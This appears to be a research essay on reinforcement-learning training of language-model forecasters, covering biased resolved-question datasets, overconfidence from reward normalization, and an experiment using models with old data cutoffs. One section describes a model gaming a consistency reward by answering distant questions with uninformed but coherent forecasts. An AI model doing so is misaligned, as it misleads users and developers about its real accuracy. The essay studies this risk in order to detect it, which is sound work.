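An outcome anchor can only use questions that have resolved, and these are not a random sample. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trains on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its test questions include whether Apple would launch an iPhone on a particular day and whether London's highest temperature would be 37 or 38°F. Such questions are short-term, easy to settle and about subjects that plenty of people have written about, unlike a question about the long-run effects of a pension reform.

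The few long-term questions that resolve early are a biased sample. Suppose a question asks whether an event with a 5% chance of happening each year will happen within ten years. About 40% of such questions will eventually resolve yes. After two years, about 10% have resolved, all of them yes, because none can resolve no before its deadline. A model trained on these resolved questions would learn that long-term questions always resolve yes.

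Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this problem in existing datasets. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early, including a question about a civil war in Sudan before 2036. Turtel and colleagues dealt with the problem in their test set by keeping only questions originally due to close before they assembled the data.

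Questions written from news articles favor events that happened, because journalists seldom report that something didn't happen. Paleka, Goel and colleagues add that the news stops covering a company when it closes, so nobody generates a question about its revenue two quarters later, which would be zero. Question sets can also cover a narrow range of topics. In ForecastBench, a widely used benchmark, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.

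A large set of resolved questions may also contain few independent outcomes. Suppose a hundred questions all depend on one evenly balanced election. A forecaster that answers 50% to each scores 0.25, while one that is certain which side will win scores either 0 or 1. Its expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but it has an even chance of a perfect score. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one with the best score will therefore tend to keep a dogmatic forecaster that happened to be right.

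The training algorithm can add yet another push toward certainty. A common method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation. *AlphaBet* shows that this shifts the forecast that training aims for. If $q_k$ is the true chance of outcome $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ happens, the new target is roughly

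$$\tilde q_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}.$$

Suppose an event has a true chance of 80% and a model's answers vary slightly around 80%. With a Brier reward, $\sigma$ is four times as large when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by $\sigma$ moves the target to about 94%. The target rises further as the forecast approaches it, so an outcome anchor with the wrong normalization can act like a confidence term. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments without other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% when rewards were divided by $\sigma$, compared with 7.9% when they weren't.

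### Accurate on near questions, merely consistent on distant ones

A model can usually tell from a question when it will resolve. It could therefore give informed answers to questions about the next few months and answer all later ones with base rates. If the two sets have no logical links, this forecaster would get the full consistency reward and lose nothing on accuracy. Links between deadlines would restrict it only slightly. If it gave an event a 20% chance of happening by 2027, it could give any probability from 20% to 100% for the same event by 2050.

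Arun imagines a similar failure in 2032, in which a model's forecasts are excellent up to a month ahead but polished and wrong at three months. Its training scored short-term forecasts against events and longer ones on how convincing they looked. A consistency reward could create the same gap in accuracy without the model intending it, because nothing in training would favor informed answers to distant questions.

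Related research gives some reason to think that a good record on near questions is limited evidence about distant ones. In *Temporal horizons in forecasting*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict how a physical or mathematical system develops step by step. They proved that solutions learned on long horizons also work well on short ones, while solutions learned on short horizons work less well on long ones. This is only an analogy, because language models forecast events in a different way. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varied greatly with the subject and wording of the question, and that adding news articles helped in some subjects and hurt in others.

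Testing this directly requires questions that are distant for the model but already have answers. A reader's comment on Arun's post suggests training a model on an old collection of text, so that the developer knows several years of outcomes that the model has never seen. Some models have much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

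A developer could take a model with a 2004 cutoff and train copies of it with different rewards. Near questions would resolve in 2005 and distant ones between 2015 and 2024.

| Copy | Reward on near questions | Reward on distant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | None |
| Outcomes only | Accuracy | None |
| Outcomes and consistency | Accuracy and consistency | Consistency |
| All outcomes | Accuracy and consistency | Accuracy and consistency |

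The developer would then test every copy on new questions of both kinds. It would be a sign of trouble if the third copy were accurate on near questions and coherent on distant ones, but had less resolution on the distant ones than the untrained copy or the copy trained only on outcomes. A low score on distant questions wouldn't by itself indicate a problem, because they are harder to forecast. OpenForecaster's accuracy, for example, declined gradually over test questions from May to August 2025. The fourth copy would show how much accuracy was achievable.

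The experiment would need several cutoff years, because the 2008 financial crisis affected so many later events that it alone could make a model with a 2004 cutoff look good or bad. The untrained copy must also have some resolution on distant questions, since otherwise consistency training would have none to destroy. This requirement may rule out the smaller historical models.

A simpler test would use a current model and only questions that resolve soon. The developer could withhold the outcomes of all questions on one topic, such as elections, while still rewarding consistency on them, and then check the model's accuracy on that topic. If the election forecasts became coherent but got worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't, forecasts on distant questions would probably be at risk too. A good result would be weaker evidence that distant forecasts are safe, because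 skill at forecasting next month's court rulings may help with next month's elections without helping with forecasts for 2050.
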